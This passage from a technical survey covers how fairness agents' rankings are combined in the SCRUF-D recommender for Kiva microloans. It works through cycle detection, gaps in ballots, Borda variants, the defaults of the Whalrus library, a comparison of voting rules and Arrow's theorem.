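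The last check is whether the ballots are single-peaked along some line. For strict ballots, the usual method builds the line from the outside in. It places the items that voters rank last at the two ends, removes them from every ballot, and repeats. If three different items are last at any stage, or if two ballots require the same item to go on opposite sides, no such line exists.

For ballots with ties, Fitzsimmons and Lackner turn the problem into a table of zeros and ones with a column for each item. Each row represents one ballot and one item, and has a 1 in the column of every item that the ballot ranks at least as high as the row's item. The profile is possibly single-peaked if the columns can be rearranged so that the ones in every row are next to each other.

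The time required depends on the kind of ballot. The table below shows how it grows with the number of ballots, *n*, and the number of items, *m*.

| Kind of ballot | In general | If one ballot is strict and complete |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | *mn* | *mn* |
| Ties only at the bottom | *m*²*n* | *mn* |
| Ties anywhere, including two-level ballots | *m*²*n* | *mn* |
| Some items ranked, perhaps with ties, and no information on the rest | NP-complete | *m*³*n* |
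| Any set of consistent pairwise comparisons | NP-complete | NP-complete |

NP-complete problems have no known algorithm that is fast on every input. The right-hand column applies to SCRUF-D, because the recommender usually supplies a strict and complete ranking of the items under consideration. The check is then manageable even when agents leave some items unranked. With 50 loans and 11 ballots, *m*³*n* is about 1.4 million, which is little work for a computer. If the designer already has a line in mind, such as loan size, checking it is also fast for every kind of ballot in the table.

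A single-peaked profile stays single-peaked if some of its voters or items drop out, so one successful test on strict ballots covers every possible allocation of agents to that list. The test for cycles may need repeating for each allocation, because a profile with no cycle under one allocation can have one under another.

For example, an early simulation by Burke and colleagues had 40 items and three agents, which protected items 1–10, items 6–10 and items 11–15. The simulation used a lottery, so the agents never voted together. Suppose they did, with cascaded ballots, and the recommender ranked item 16 above item 1 and item 1 above item 6. If only the recommender and the first two agents vote, there is a cycle: 16 beats 1, 1 beats 6, and 6 beats 16. The third agent protects none of these items, so it ranks them in the recommender's order. Adding its ballot ties 6 and 16 at two votes each,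 which removes the cycle.

Since allocation changes from user to user, the system should recompute the margins for every list. With 50 loans and 11 ballots, that takes 13,475 comparisons per list.

### How often cycles occur

Cycles are rare in large elections. An analysis of 883 three-candidate contests with 350 to 1,957 voters each, drawn from ballots held by the Electoral Reform Society, found cycles in 0.7% of them. Cycles are more common in smaller groups. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, examined 10,354 non-political polls and found cycles in 17% of those with at least 10 votes, compared with 2.1% of those with at least 100 and 1.2% of those with at least 300.

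Single-peaked profiles are also rare. Fitzsimmons and Lackner tested all 379 profiles of complete rankings with ties then in PrefLib, a public library of preference data, and found that none was possibly single-peaked. They did not find this surprising, since a small change to one voter's ballot can break the condition. The tests took 0.8 seconds on average and 20.2 seconds at most, although some profiles had more than 1,000 items or more than 25,000 distinct ballots.

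Together, these figures suggest that failing the line test is normal and is weak evidence of whether a cycle exists. The figures are a poor guide to how often fairness agents' rankings will form cycles. Kiva may need 5 to 10 agents, a very small electorate, to rank a long list of candidates, and both conditions tend to make cycles more likely. If 25 voters rank the candidates at random, there is no Condorcet winner 8.4% of the time with three candidates and 47.5% with ten.

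Fairness agents don't rank at random, but they also differ from a population of voters. In a large electorate, many people have similar views, and individual quirks tend to cancel out. Each fairness agent, however, has a different feature, and adding an agent usually adds a feature.

Cascading makes the ballots agree on most pairs, since every agent copies the recommender's ranking wherever it can. But it also supplied the extra votes that completed the cycle in the three-loan example.

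The condition for two agents gives a rough estimate of how often cycles occur. Suppose a list has 50 loans, two of them large, a fifth of all loans come from under-funded countries, and country, size and the recommender's order are unrelated. The chance that at least one large loan comes from an under-funded country is 1 − 0.8² = 36%. In nearly nine out of ten of those lists, the recommender would rank an unprotected loan above a loan that only one agent protects, and that loan above one that both agents protect. With equal weights and cascaded ballots, about a third of all lists would therefore contain a cycle.

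The one-fifth share is an assumption, and real features may be correlated. If large loans come mostly from well-funded countries, fewer loans will be in both groups and cycles will be less common. If the recommender favours popular items and ranks loans with both features near the bottom, a list that contains such a loan is even more likely to have a cycle.

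## Handling items that some agents do not rank

The tests for cycles assumed that every ballot covers the same loans, but in practice ballots may have gaps. Burke and colleagues point out that a recommender almost always returns only the top of its ranking, cut off at a certain number of items or a certain score. A fairness agent may search further. If the Size agent searches Kiva's whole catalogue for loans above $5,000, most of the loans it finds will not be on the recommender's list. A voting rule cannot place these loans until someone decides how to interpret a missing entry.

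The recommender's list covers only a small part of the catalogue. In the 2023 experiments by Aird and colleagues, each lender's list contained 50 of the 2,673 items in the Kiva data. For the simulated data, the researchers drew 200 of 5,000 items at random for each user and kept the 50 with the highest ratings. Each simulated list therefore omitted 4,950 items, and the list alone does not show which 150 of them were rated too low and which 4,800 were never rated.

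A fairness agent's preference function accepts any item, so a program can usually fill gaps in the agent's ballot easily by looking up the size or country of each loan it has not yet ranked. Gaps in the recommender's ballot are harder to fill because a predicted rating depends on data about the lender and the loan, and that data may not exist.

### Avoiding the gaps or filling them

Aird and colleagues avoided gaps in the rankings by letting fairness agents rank only the items that the recommender had returned. Every item in the vote then has a real predicted rating, and the agents cannot bring in a loan of no interest to the lender. But an agent can only promote what is already on the list, so the restriction does most harm to the groups that the recommender already neglects. If 4% of loans are large and the recommender's choices are unrelated to size, 13% of 50-loan lists will contain no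 large loan, and the Size agent can do nothing for those lenders. If the recommender picks large loans half as often, 36% of lists will contain none.

Burke and colleagues suggested two workarounds for agents that search more widely, but did not test either. One is to make the recommender return a minimum number of items that matter to the participating agents, such as its usual 50 loans plus its three highest-scoring large loans. SCRUF-D can do this because it chooses the participating agents before it merges any lists. The added loans have real predicted ratings, so nobody has to invent them. Unlike a quota on the final list, the minimum only makes these loans candidates, and they may all still lose the vote.

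Ranks on the extended list do not show how far down the catalogue the added loans came from. A large loan that the recommender would place 900th becomes 51st there. A rule that uses only ranks will treat it as just one place below the 50th loan, which helps the Size agent more than the predicted ratings justify.

The other workaround is to assign a default score to items that a voter has not ranked. This takes the least work because it needs no extra predictions.

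A more thorough approach is to predict the missing scores. Nguyen, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus-Driven Group Recommendation on Sparse Explicit Feedback*, do this for groups of people who have each rated only a few items:

1. For each person, the system finds others with similar tastes and uses their ratings to predict the missing ones.
2. It pools the top items from every member's list, then adds items that rank well across the group as a whole.
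3. It combines the members' actual or predicted ratings for each item in the pool.

The system predicts each member's missing ratings before combining everyone's ratings, so even an item on only one member's list has a rating from everyone. It starts with the person's own average rating and adjusts it by how far similar people rated the item above or below their own averages, giving more weight to people who are more similar. Suppose someone's average rating is 3, and two similar people rated an item 1 point and 0.5 points above their own averages. If their similarity weights are 0.8 and 0.4, the prediction is 3 + (0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5) / 1.2 = 3.83.

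Such predictions can be poor when data is scarce. Cosine similarity, a common measure, makes two people look identical whenever they have rated only one item in common, so Nguyen and colleagues also account for how much the two sets of rated items overlap. If no similar person has rated the item, the formula has nothing to average and the designer still needs a default.

| Approach | Status |
|---|---|
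| Agents rank only the recommender's list | Aird and colleagues implemented it in SCRUF-D |
| The recommender returns a minimum number of items for each agent | Burke and colleagues proposed it |
| Missing items get a default score | Burke and colleagues proposed it |
| The system predicts missing scores | Nguyen and colleagues implemented it for groups of people |

### A default score can decide the order

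Add a loan d to the three-loan example. It is above $5,000, so the Size agent protects it along with c, but the recommender has not scored it. Give the recommender a weight of 0.75 and the Size agent a weight of 0.25, with a bonus of 1 for each large loan. The totals for the other loans are 0.675 for a, 0.525 for b and 0.55 for c. The total for d depends on the default:

| Default for d's missing score | Total for d | Final order |
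|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | a, c, b, d |
| The list's minimum, 0.4 | 0.55 | a, then c and d tied, then b |
| The list's mean, 0.667 | 0.75 | d, a, c, b |

The default alone moves d from last place to first, although no agent has changed its ballot.

If the recommender scored the whole catalogue and returned its best three loans, d's real score can't be above 0.4, because otherwise d would have been on the list. The mean score of the three listed loans is therefore too high for d. Those loans were selected for their high scores, so their mean is a poor guide to the score of a loan that was not selected. The average for the whole catalogue would be more cautious. If it were 0.2, d would have a total of 0.4 and come last.

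A new loan is different, because the recommender may have no data on it. Its real score could be anywhere from 0 to 1, which would put its total between 0.25 and 1. A default of zero treats missing data as a complete lack of interest, and keeps new loans off the lists that might have provided the data. Zero is even harsher when ratings run from 1 to 5, because it is below the lowest rating a lender can give.

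A designer can check whether the default matters by running the vote with the lowest and highest plausible values. If the site shows only two loans and d was below the cut-off, a default of 0 gives a and c, while a default of 0.4 gives a and either c or d. Only second place is in doubt, and a small penalty for unscored items would break the tie. If the two runs give very different lists, computing the real score is worthwhile. Voting theorists study a similar question about "possible winners", which Fitzsimmons and Lackner define as candidates that win under at least one way of completing the ballots.

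### Three reasons why an item may be missing

The right treatment depends on why the item is missing:

- *The voter ranks it lower.* The recommender scored d at 0.3 and cut the list off at 0.4. The gap then contains information, because d belongs below every loan on the list.
- *The voter has not seen it.* The recommender has never scored d. The gap is not evidence against d, so the system should predict a score or leave the recommender out of comparisons that involve d.
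- *The item is outside the voter's concern.* A Gender Parity agent may have no reason to rank a loan to a mixed cooperative above or below loans to individual men and women. More data would not help, because the concern does not apply to this loan.

Two agents may leave out the same loan for different reasons. When the Country agent lists only loans from under-funded countries, it leaves out loan *a* because *a* is not protected, and its two-level ballot would put *a* below the loans it lists. This differs from leaving out a loan because its country is missing from the database.

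Fitzsimmons and Lackner draw a related distinction between "intrinsic" gaps, where the voter can't or won't give a full ranking, and "epistemic" gaps, where the voter could give one but the information is not available in time. A score that the recommender computed but did not return is an epistemic gap, while the mixed cooperative's gap is intrinsic. Voting theory can represent both kinds as partial orders, the subject of *Voting with Partial Orders* (2024). On such a ballot, some pairs of items have no order. It differs from a ranking with all the missing items at the bottom, although a program may store both as the same short list.

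### Borda points on short ballots

The same problem arises with rules that use ranks. The Borda rule, for instance, gives an item one point for every item below it on a ballot and adds up the points. Suppose the recommender submits a, b, c, the Country agent submits b, c, and the Size agent submits d, c. All three have equal weight. With four items, first place earns 3 points, second place 2 and third place 1, but there are several ways to score the items that a ballot leaves out:

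| Treatment of unranked items | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero points (pessimistic) | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Equal shares of the leftover points (averaged) | 4 | 5.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| The points for the next free place (optimistic) | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Zero, with fewer points for the ranked items on shorter ballots | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| The same points as the last ranked item (shortsighted) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 6 |

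On the Country agent's ballot, loans b and c get 3 and 2 points. The agent does not rank loans a and d, so in the averaged version each gets 0.5 points, the average of 1 point for third place and 0 for fourth. In the optimistic version, each gets the full 1 point for third place.

In the shorter-ballot version, the last ranked item gets 1 point, the next one up gets 2, and so on, so the top item on a two-item ballot gets only 2. This version always produces the same order as the optimistic version, because on any one ballot the two versions differ by the same number of points for every item.

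Loan c ties for first place in the pessimistic version and comes last in the shortsighted one. It is the last item on all three ballots, so it does well only if unranked items are treated as worse than c. Terzopoulou and Endriss (2021), in *The Borda class*, note that the shortsighted version suits ballots whose unranked items are not comparable with the ranked ones. It would suit agents that leave items out because their concern does not apply to those items, but it would give a and d too much credit for a Country agent that leaves out unprotected loans.

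*The Borda class* deals mainly with ballots that rank unlisted items below listed ones. It proves that the three main versions follow from different principles:

- *Pessimistic.* An item's performance should not depend on how many other items share the bottom of a ballot with it.
- *Optimistic.* If a voter moves an item from the unranked group to the last ranked place, this should not affect whether the items already ranked above it win.
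- *Averaged.* If, for every pair of items, as many voters prefer x to y as prefer y to x, then all the items should tie.

Each principle selects one rule from a family. All the rules in this family keep the usual one-point difference between consecutive ranked items, and they differ only in the score they give unranked items. *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots* (2020) allows that score to be any value from zero up to the score of the last ranked place.

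For example, if two agents list only loan x, a third submits y, z, x, and a fourth submits z, y, x, every pair of loans is tied. The pessimistic version gives x 4 points and the others 3 each, so x wins because its supporters submitted short ballots. The optimistic version gives x 4 points and the others 5 each. The averaged version gives all three loans 4 points. It is the natural choice for designers who want Borda scores to be consistent with pairwise margins, since its scores are based on the sum of each item's margins over the others.

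The pessimistic version can choose an item that loses to every other item. In an example from Terzopoulou and Endriss with nine voters and four items, four voters list only a, and the other five rank all four items with a last. Every other item beats a by five to four, but a gets 12 points and the others get 10 each. Under the averaged version, the others would get 14 each and a would come last. Fairness agents could easily produce such rankings, because several concerns may protect the same single loan on a list.

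Peter Emerson made a different objection in *The original Borda count and partial voting* (2013). If first place earns full points however short the ballot is, and unranked items earn nothing, voters help their favourite most by listing nothing else. If everyone does this, the Borda count becomes a count of first choices. Emerson prefers Borda's original formula, in which the last item listed earns 1 point, so longer ballots give more points to the favourite.

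In SCRUF-D, a single organisation writes the agents, so this incentive matters less. But ballots can be short for honest reasons, and the default still determines how much influence they have. Suppose the recommender ranks 50 loans and a Size agent with equal weight lists only the two large ones. The Size agent's top loan gets 49 points from its ballot. Other loans get 0, 23.5 or 47 points, depending on the version:

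- Under the pessimistic version, the large loan can overtake an ordinary loan that the recommender ranked up to 48 places higher.
- Under the averaged version, it can overtake one up to 25 places higher.
- Under the optimistic version, it can overtake only the loan directly above it.

A designer who chose the optimistic version to stop short ballots from having too much power would leave the Size agent with almost none.

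### Comparing short lists and fusing search results

Another approach is to measure how far apart two lists are, then look for the result that is closest to all the ballots. On complete rankings, the Kendall distance counts the pairs of items that two rankings put in opposite orders. Ronald Fagin, Ravi Kumar and D. Sivakumar extended it to lists of the top *k* items in *Comparing Top k Lists* (2003). Their version looks at every pair of items that appear on at least one of the two lists:

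- If both lists contain both items, the pair adds 1 when the orders differ and 0 when they agree.
- If one list contains both items and the other contains only one, the missing item counts as lower on the second list. The pair adds 1 if this contradicts the first list.
- If each list contains a different one of the two items, the pair adds 1, because each list implies that its own item is better.
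- If one list contains both items and the other contains neither, the pair adds a penalty *p* between 0 and 1.

The penalty is needed because the second list does not order the pair. Setting *p* to 0 assumes that the lists would have agreed, while setting it to 0.5 gives the average penalty if both orders were equally likely.

For example, the recommender's top two are a and b, and the Size agent's are d and c. The four pairs with one item from each list add 1 each to the distance, and the pairs a–b and c–d add *p* each, for a total of 4 + 2*p*. The Country agent's top two are b and c, and their distance from the recommender's is 2, whatever the penalty.

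When the system must rank every item, the penalty *p* does not affect which ranking is closest, because a pair with neither item on a ballot adds *p* whichever item the final ranking puts first. The penalty can matter when the output is a short list, because a higher penalty counts against lists that share few items with the ballots. In either case, the method places missing items below listed ones, so it is not suitable for items that an agent has never seen.

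Search engines often merge result lists with *reciprocal rank fusion*, which Gordon Cormack, Charles Clarke and Stefan Büttcher introduced in 2009. An item gets 1/(60 + *r*) points from each list that includes it, where *r* is its rank on that list, and nothing from the others. The inventors chose the constant 60 based on pilot tests, and it keeps the top few places from dominating the result.

In the four-loan example, c gets 1/63 + 1/62 + 1/62 = 0.048 points, b gets 0.033, and a and d get 0.016 each. Loan c wins because it is on all three lists, even though it is last on each. With this constant, being absent from a list lowers an item's score much more than being ranked low on it. An item in 50th place on two lists gets 0.018 points and beats an item in first place on only one.

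This method is sensible if each list comes from a search of the same documents for the same query, because agreement between the searches is evidence that a document is relevant. It is less suitable for fairness agents, whose lists differ by design. It would favour loans that serve several concerns, which a designer may want, but it would give little help to a loan that serves only one neglected concern.

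### Absent and unordered items in Whalrus

These questions also arise in software, where default settings may determine the answers without the designer noticing. SCRUF-D uses Whalrus, an open-source Python library, for its voting rules. According to the documentation for Whalrus' *Ballot*, a voter may have left out a candidate because they disliked it or did not know about it. The library therefore has two categories for missing items: *unordered* items, which were available to the voter but not ranked, and *absent* items, which were not available to the voter.

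By default, Whalrus' *ScorerBorda* places unordered items below ranked ones and absent items, which the voter never saw, at the bottom. Items that are tied, unordered or absent split the points for their group's places equally. In the documentation's example with seven candidates, a voter ranks a above b and c, which are tied, and leaves d and e unordered, while f and g are absent. Candidate a gets 6 points, b and c get 4.5 each, d and e get 2.5 each, and f and g get 0.5 each.

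The designer can give absent items no score instead of a score of zero. The Borda rule in *Source code for whalrus.rules.rule_borda* (Bouveret, Chevaleyre and Durand) averages the scores, so a ballot that omits an item would then have no effect on that item's result. In the four-loan example, a and d would each average 3, b would average 2.5 and c would average 1.67. This is fairer to unseen items, but an item that one agent ranks first and nobody else has seen can tie for the top.

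Whalrus treats absent items differently when it compares items in pairs. According to the documentation for Whalrus' *MatrixWeightedMajority*, a ranked item beats an unordered one by default, but a ballot has no say on any pair that includes an absent item. The same three short ballots can therefore give opposite results:

| Pair | Missing items recorded as absent | Missing items recorded as unordered |
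|---|---|---|
| a and b | a wins | tie |
| a and c | a wins | c wins |
| b and c | b wins | b wins |
| a and d | no comparison | tie |
| b and d | no comparison | b wins |
| c and d | d wins | c wins |

Loan c loses to all three other loans in the middle column but beats two of them in the right-hand column. The default Borda scores are the same either way because no ballot here has both kinds of missing item.

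A programmer can easily choose the wrong column by accident. If a ballot in Whalrus' *BallotOrder* has no separate list of available candidates, the library treats every candidate the ballot doesn't mention as absent. Passing in the Country agent's "b, c" without the full list of loans therefore marks a and d as loans the agent never saw, when the agent left them out because they are not protected.

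Absent items can also give an agent with little weight too much influence. Whalrus reports each pairwise result as a share of the weight that counted for that pair. If the Size agent has only 5% of the total weight but is the only voter to have seen both c and d, its preference for d counts as a 100% majority. Whalrus' version of Ranked Pairs, a rule that gives priority to the largest majorities, uses these shares by default, as the documentation for *MatrixRankedPairs* shows. The Size agent's preference could then take priority over an 80% majority on a pair that every agent voted on. A designer can prevent this by counting each missing comparison as half a vote for each side, which would reduce the 100% to 52.5%.

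These settings mattered less in the 2023 experiments because the agents ranked only items on the recommender's list. They would matter if an agent could add its own items.

### Language-model agents that propose their own lists

Gaps in the rankings can become normal when the agents are language models. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework in which each stakeholder in a recommender system has at least one agent. In its tourism example, the stakeholders are the traveller, businesses such as hotels, and third parties such as local communities. Each agent searches for suitable places and proposes its own ranked list, and a voting rule such as Borda or Ranked Pairs merges the lists. The framework is conceptual, and its description of the voting step does not specify how to count a place that appears on only some of the lists.

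Suppose three agents each propose ten places and no place appears twice. There are 30 candidates, and each agent has left out 20 of them. Give the traveller's agent a weight of 0.5, the businesses' agent 0.3 and the communities' agent 0.2, then use Borda points to choose a final list of ten:

| Points for unranked places | From the traveller's agent | From the businesses' agent | From the communities' agent |
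|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pessimistic) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9.5 (averaged) | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 19 (optimistic) | 6 | 4 | 0 |

With a default of zero, even the tenth choice of the traveller's agent (0.5 × 20 = 10 points) beats the first choice of the businesses' agent (0.3 × 29 = 8.7 points). The final list therefore copies the proposals of the traveller's agent, even though the other agents also have weight. The communities' agent gets none of its proposals onto the list under any of the three versions.

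A second round of voting would remove most of the gaps. The system could pool the 30 places and ask each agent to rank them all, without revealing who proposed which. This would follow the framework's rule that agents cannot see one another's policies or preferences. But it would require more model calls, and Forster and colleagues already regard the cost and delay of running several agents as a problem. They suggest that a conventional recommender could represent the traveller and simple rules could represent the providers, instead of language models. Such agents could score the pooled places with little computation.

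Language models can also propose places that do not exist or do not fit the request. Forster and colleagues describe a tourism system by Banerjee and colleagues that has separate agents for popularity, sustainability and personal taste, and combines several rounds of negotiation with voting. Banerjee and colleagues found that the method of merging the proposals critically affected how often the system hallucinated and how stable its results were. A place that only one agent proposes may be a good option that the others missed, or it may not exist. A default score does not distinguish between these cases, so the system should check every proposal against a verified catalogue before interpreting its absence from the other lists.

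## Choosing the rule that combines the rankings

When majorities form a cycle, no final order can respect them all, so the list that the user sees depends on the voting rule as well as the ballots. To see how much the rule matters, take the three-loan example and give each voter less than half of the weight:

| Voter | Weight | Cascaded ballot | Numerical scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender | 0.40 | a, b, c | a 0.9, b 0.7, c 0.4 |
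| Country agent | 0.35 | b, c, a | a 0, b 0.5, c 0.5 |
| Size agent | 0.25 | c, a, b | a 0, b 0, c 0.5 |

Support for a over b is 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. Support for b over c is 0.75, and support for c over a is 0.60. Each of the three loans comes first under at least one of five well-known rules.

### Five rules on the same three loans

*Borda* gives an item one point for every item ranked below it on a ballot, multiplies those points by the ballot's weight, and adds the results across ballots. Loan b gets 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 1.10. Loan a gets 1.05 and loan c gets 0.85, so the order is b, a, c.

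*Copeland* compares every pair of items and gives a point to the one with majority support. Each loan wins one comparison and loses one, so all three tie. The size of a majority doesn't matter, so the loans stay tied under any weights that give each voter less than half of the total.

*Ranked Pairs* does use the size of the majorities:

1. Sort the majorities from largest to smallest: b over c (0.75), a over b (0.65), c over a (0.60).
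2. Accept each one in turn, unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted.
3. Read the final order from the accepted majorities.

The rule accepts b over c and a over b. It skips c over a, which would complete the cycle, so the order is a, b, c.

*Kemeny* scores each possible final order by adding up, for every pair, the weight of the ballots that agree with it, then picks the order with the highest total. The order a, b, c wins with 1.80, the sum of 0.65 for a over b, 0.75 for b over c and 0.40 for a over c. The runner-up is b, c, a with 1.70, and the other four orders score between 1.20 and 1.50. The winning order also has the smallest total Kendall distance from the ballots, counting each ballot by its weight.

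*Rescoring* adds up the weighted numerical scores instead of using the cascaded ballots. With a bonus of 0.5 for each protected feature, loan c gets 0.40 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.460. Loan b gets 0.455 and loan a gets 0.360.

| Rule | Final order | Totals |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | b, a, c | 1.10, 1.05, 0.85 |
| Copeland | all tied | 1 win each |
| Ranked Pairs | a, b, c | not applicable |
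| Kemeny | a, b, c | agreement of 1.80 |
| Rescoring | c, b, a | 0.460, 0.455, 0.360 |

Rescoring gives the exact reverse of the order from Ranked Pairs and Kemeny.

With equal weights, the ballots are as symmetrical as those of Ana, Ben and Carla, so any rule that uses only the rankings and treats all voters alike and all items alike must tie the three loans. Rescoring would still rank them c, b, a, because the scores are not symmetrical.

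When the weights are unequal, Ranked Pairs and Kemeny break the tie in this cycle by returning the heaviest voter's ballot. Each majority has exactly one opponent, so the smallest majority is the one that the heaviest voter opposes, and both rules overrule it. With the weights above, they return the recommender's ranking, as if there were no fairness agents. If the recommender had a weight of 0.37 and the Country agent 0.38, they would return b, c, a instead. A designer who gets such a result should check whether a small change in the weights would overturn it.

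### A longer list

Kemeny and Ranked Pairs can differ when a cycle includes more than three items. Kemeny may overrule one large majority to preserve several smaller ones, while Ranked Pairs overrules a majority only if it contradicts majorities that are each at least as large.

In the six-loan example with equal weights and both agents voting, loans 6, 4, 5 and 2 form a cycle. The rules fill the three places on the list as follows:

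| Rule | Top three loans |
|---|---|
| Borda | 6, 2, then 4 and 5 tied |
| Copeland | 6 and 2 tied, then 4 and 5 tied |
| Ranked Pairs | depends on the tie-break |
| Kemeny | 2, 6, 4 |
| Rescoring, bonus of 0.5 | 2, 5, 6 |

Kemeny needs to overrule only one majority, 5 over 2, because every cycle among these loans includes it. Ranked Pairs orders majorities by size, but 12 of the 15 are the same size, so it needs another way to break the ties. A designer could use the recommender's ranking, which would give the recommender extra influence.

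Every rule that returns a definite order puts loan 2 first or second, although the recommender's predicted score for it is 0.0. It is the only loan that both agents protect, and together they have two thirds of the weight. The ranking rules do not use the predicted score, and in rescoring, two bonuses outweigh it in this case.

Borda also departs from the majorities outside the cycle. It puts loan 1 above loan 3, by 5 points to 4, although the recommender and the Health agent both rank loan 3 higher. This is because the Africa agent ranks loan 1 several places above loan 3, and Borda treats the size of that gap as strength of preference. Copeland, Ranked Pairs and Kemeny follow the majority here. They also return the complete majority order whenever every pair has a winner and there is no cycle, so the choice among these three matters only when majorities tie or form a cycle.

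That property makes them a poor choice when the recommender has more than half of the weight, because its ranking is then the majority order. In *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation*, Aird, Štefancová and colleagues (2024) gave the recommender a weight of 0.6 under Borda. At that weight, Borda still gives the agents a limited effect. If a single agent had the remaining 0.4 and protected only the loan in 50th place, that loan would rise to about 30th, which is too low for most users to see.

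### When a loan drops out

Loans on a microlending site disappear as lenders fill them, so it matters whether removing one loan changes the order of the others. In the three-loan list, Borda ranks b first, a second and c last. If c is removed, a moves ahead of b, because 0.65 of the weight supports a over b. Loan b was ahead only because the Country agent ranked c between b and a, which gave b a two-point lead over a on that ballot.

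Ranked Pairs and Kemeny have the same weakness in a milder form. If loan b drops out of the ranking a, b, c, then c moves above a, with 0.60 support. But removing the first or last item from a Kemeny ranking never changes the order of the rest. If another order of the remaining items had more agreement, putting the removed item back in its old place would give a complete ranking that beat the original, so the original could not have won. A site can therefore take a fully funded loan off the top of a Kemeny list without running the vote again.

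Rescoring has no such dependence, because each loan's total uses only its own scores. But a designer can reintroduce it by accident by rescaling the recommender's scores for each list, for example so that the best score becomes 1 and the worst becomes 0. Loans a, b and c then have recommender scores of 1, 0.6 and 0 and totals of 0.400, 0.415 and 0.300, so b is first. Without c, loan b has the worst recommender score on the list, so that score falls to 0 and its total to 0.175, and loan a moves ahead. Using one fixed scale for all lists avoids this.

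### Running time and explanation

According to Aird, Štefancová and colleagues, the running time of Borda and rescoring grows roughly in proportion to the number of items, and that of Copeland grows with the square of that number. All three take a computer very little time on a list of 50 loans. Ranked Pairs must also sort the majorities and check whether each one would create a cycle, but this is still manageable for lists of this length. In 2023, Aird and colleagues tested Ranked Pairs in SCRUF-D alongside Borda, Copeland and rescoring.

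Kemeny is the exception, because finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems mentioned earlier. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved this in 1989, and later work showed that it holds even with four voters, the number in a SCRUF-D vote with a recommender and three agents. Trying every order of 50 loans would mean checking about 3 × 10⁶⁴ rankings.

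In practice, the difficulty depends on the size of the cyclic groups. If the majorities are transitive, sorting the items by majority gives the best ranking, because it agrees with the side that has more weight on every pair. If there are cycles, only the order within each cyclic group has to be searched, because when one group beats another, all its items belong above all of the other's. The six loans have one cyclic group of four, so there are 24 orders to compare instead of 720. A standard method that builds the ranking from smaller sets of items needs about a million sets for a group of 20, but more than 10¹⁵ for a group of 50. A site could use Kemeny for small groups and Ranked Pairs for large ones, provided it records which rule produced each list.

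The rules also differ in what a site could tell a borrower whose loan ranked low. Rescoring is the easiest to explain, because the site can show the loan's total and how each feature contributed. Borda points are easy to add up, but they depend on the other loans. Under Ranked Pairs, the site would tell the borrower with loan c that 60% of the weight favoured c over a, but that this majority was overridden because it contradicted two larger ones. Under Kemeny, the site could simply say that no other order agrees with the ballots more, but the borrower would have to trust a computer to confirm it.

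### Arrow's theorem

The trouble with dropped-out loans is an instance of a general limit. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule can turn a profile of rankings into one ranking while meeting four conditions. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, explains them without technicalities, and they carry over to recommendation lists:

- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule must return a ranking for every possible profile.
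- *Weak Pareto.* If every ballot ranks x above y, so does the final list.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The final order of x and y depends only on how the ballots order x and y.
- *Non-dictatorship.* No voter is such that whenever it ranks x above y, so does the final list.

Arrow proved that with three or more items, no rule meets all four. With only two items, a simple majority vote does.

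Borda, Copeland, Ranked Pairs and Kemeny all give up independence. Deciding each pair by majority would preserve it, but the majorities can form a cycle, which is not a ranking. A designer can also keep independence by giving up non-dictatorship. Okasha describes a *serial dictatorship*, in which one criterion decides every pair it can and other criteria only break its ties. A cascaded ballot has this form, with a fairness agent as the dictator and the recommender as the tie-breaker. Showing the user the Size agent's cascaded ballot as the final list would satisfy the other three conditions but ignore the Country agent. If the Country agent were added second, someone would have to justify the order of precedence, a problem Okasha also notes for scientific criteria.

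The theorem rules out one combination of four guarantees. It does not imply that every rule performs badly on every profile, or even that conflicts are common, so it is still worth looking for a good rule. The practical question is whether fairness agents need all four.

### Do fairness agents meet Arrow's assumptions?

Unrestricted domain makes sense in an election because people may rank the candidates however they like. But the sizes of the loans on the list determine a Size agent's two-level ballot. There are 13 possible rankings of three loans if ties are allowed, so three unconstrained voters could produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles. If two of the voters are fairness agents with fixed ballots and only the recommender's ranking can vary, there are 13 possible profiles.

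Philosophers of science have debated a very similar problem. Thomas Kuhn held that scientists judge theories by several criteria, such as accuracy, simplicity and scope, and that no single correct formula combines them. Okasha treated each criterion as a voter that ranks the rival theories, as SCRUF-D does with fairness concerns. If Arrow's conditions apply, there is no acceptable formula at all, which is worse than Kuhn's problem of having many and no way to choose among them. Okasha found unrestricted domain reasonable because a rule should handle whatever rankings the criteria produce. Okasha allowed for exceptions, such as two criteria with a built-in trade-off, but doubted that such trade-offs always exist or would be enough to avoid the theorem.

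Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, replied that the theories limit the possible rankings. Morreau built a small model in which seven theories compete on simplicity and fit with the data. An unrestricted domain would contain more than 2.2 billion profiles, but at most 511 can occur. New data can change which theory fits best, but a theory's simplicity depends only on its content, so there is just one correct ranking by simplicity. Versions of Arrow's theorem with weaker domain conditions usually still need three alternatives that every criterion could rank in any order, and a single criterion with a fixed ranking rules that out.

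The same objection applies to fairness agents on any one list, but a website uses one rule for thousands of loans, and different loans show different patterns. Morreau proved a related theorem for this situation. A domain is *rich* if, for every way that the criteria could rank three alternatives, some three alternatives are ranked that way. In a rich domain, no rule can meet weak Pareto and non-dictatorship while also being *neutral*. A neutral rule ranks any two pairs of items the same way if they are ranked the same way on every ballot, so it also meets independence.

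Morreau points out that neutrality is optional in science, since simplicity may deserve more weight in physics than in ecology. A lending site could likewise use different weights for farming and retail loans. But it has too many loans within each sector to write a rule for every pair, so it needs neutrality there in practice.

Whether the domain is rich depends on the ballots. Three agents that submit graded ballots on loan size, funding rate and repayment length could probably produce every pattern somewhere in a large catalogue, unless these features are closely correlated. If every pattern does occur, Morreau's theorem would apply.

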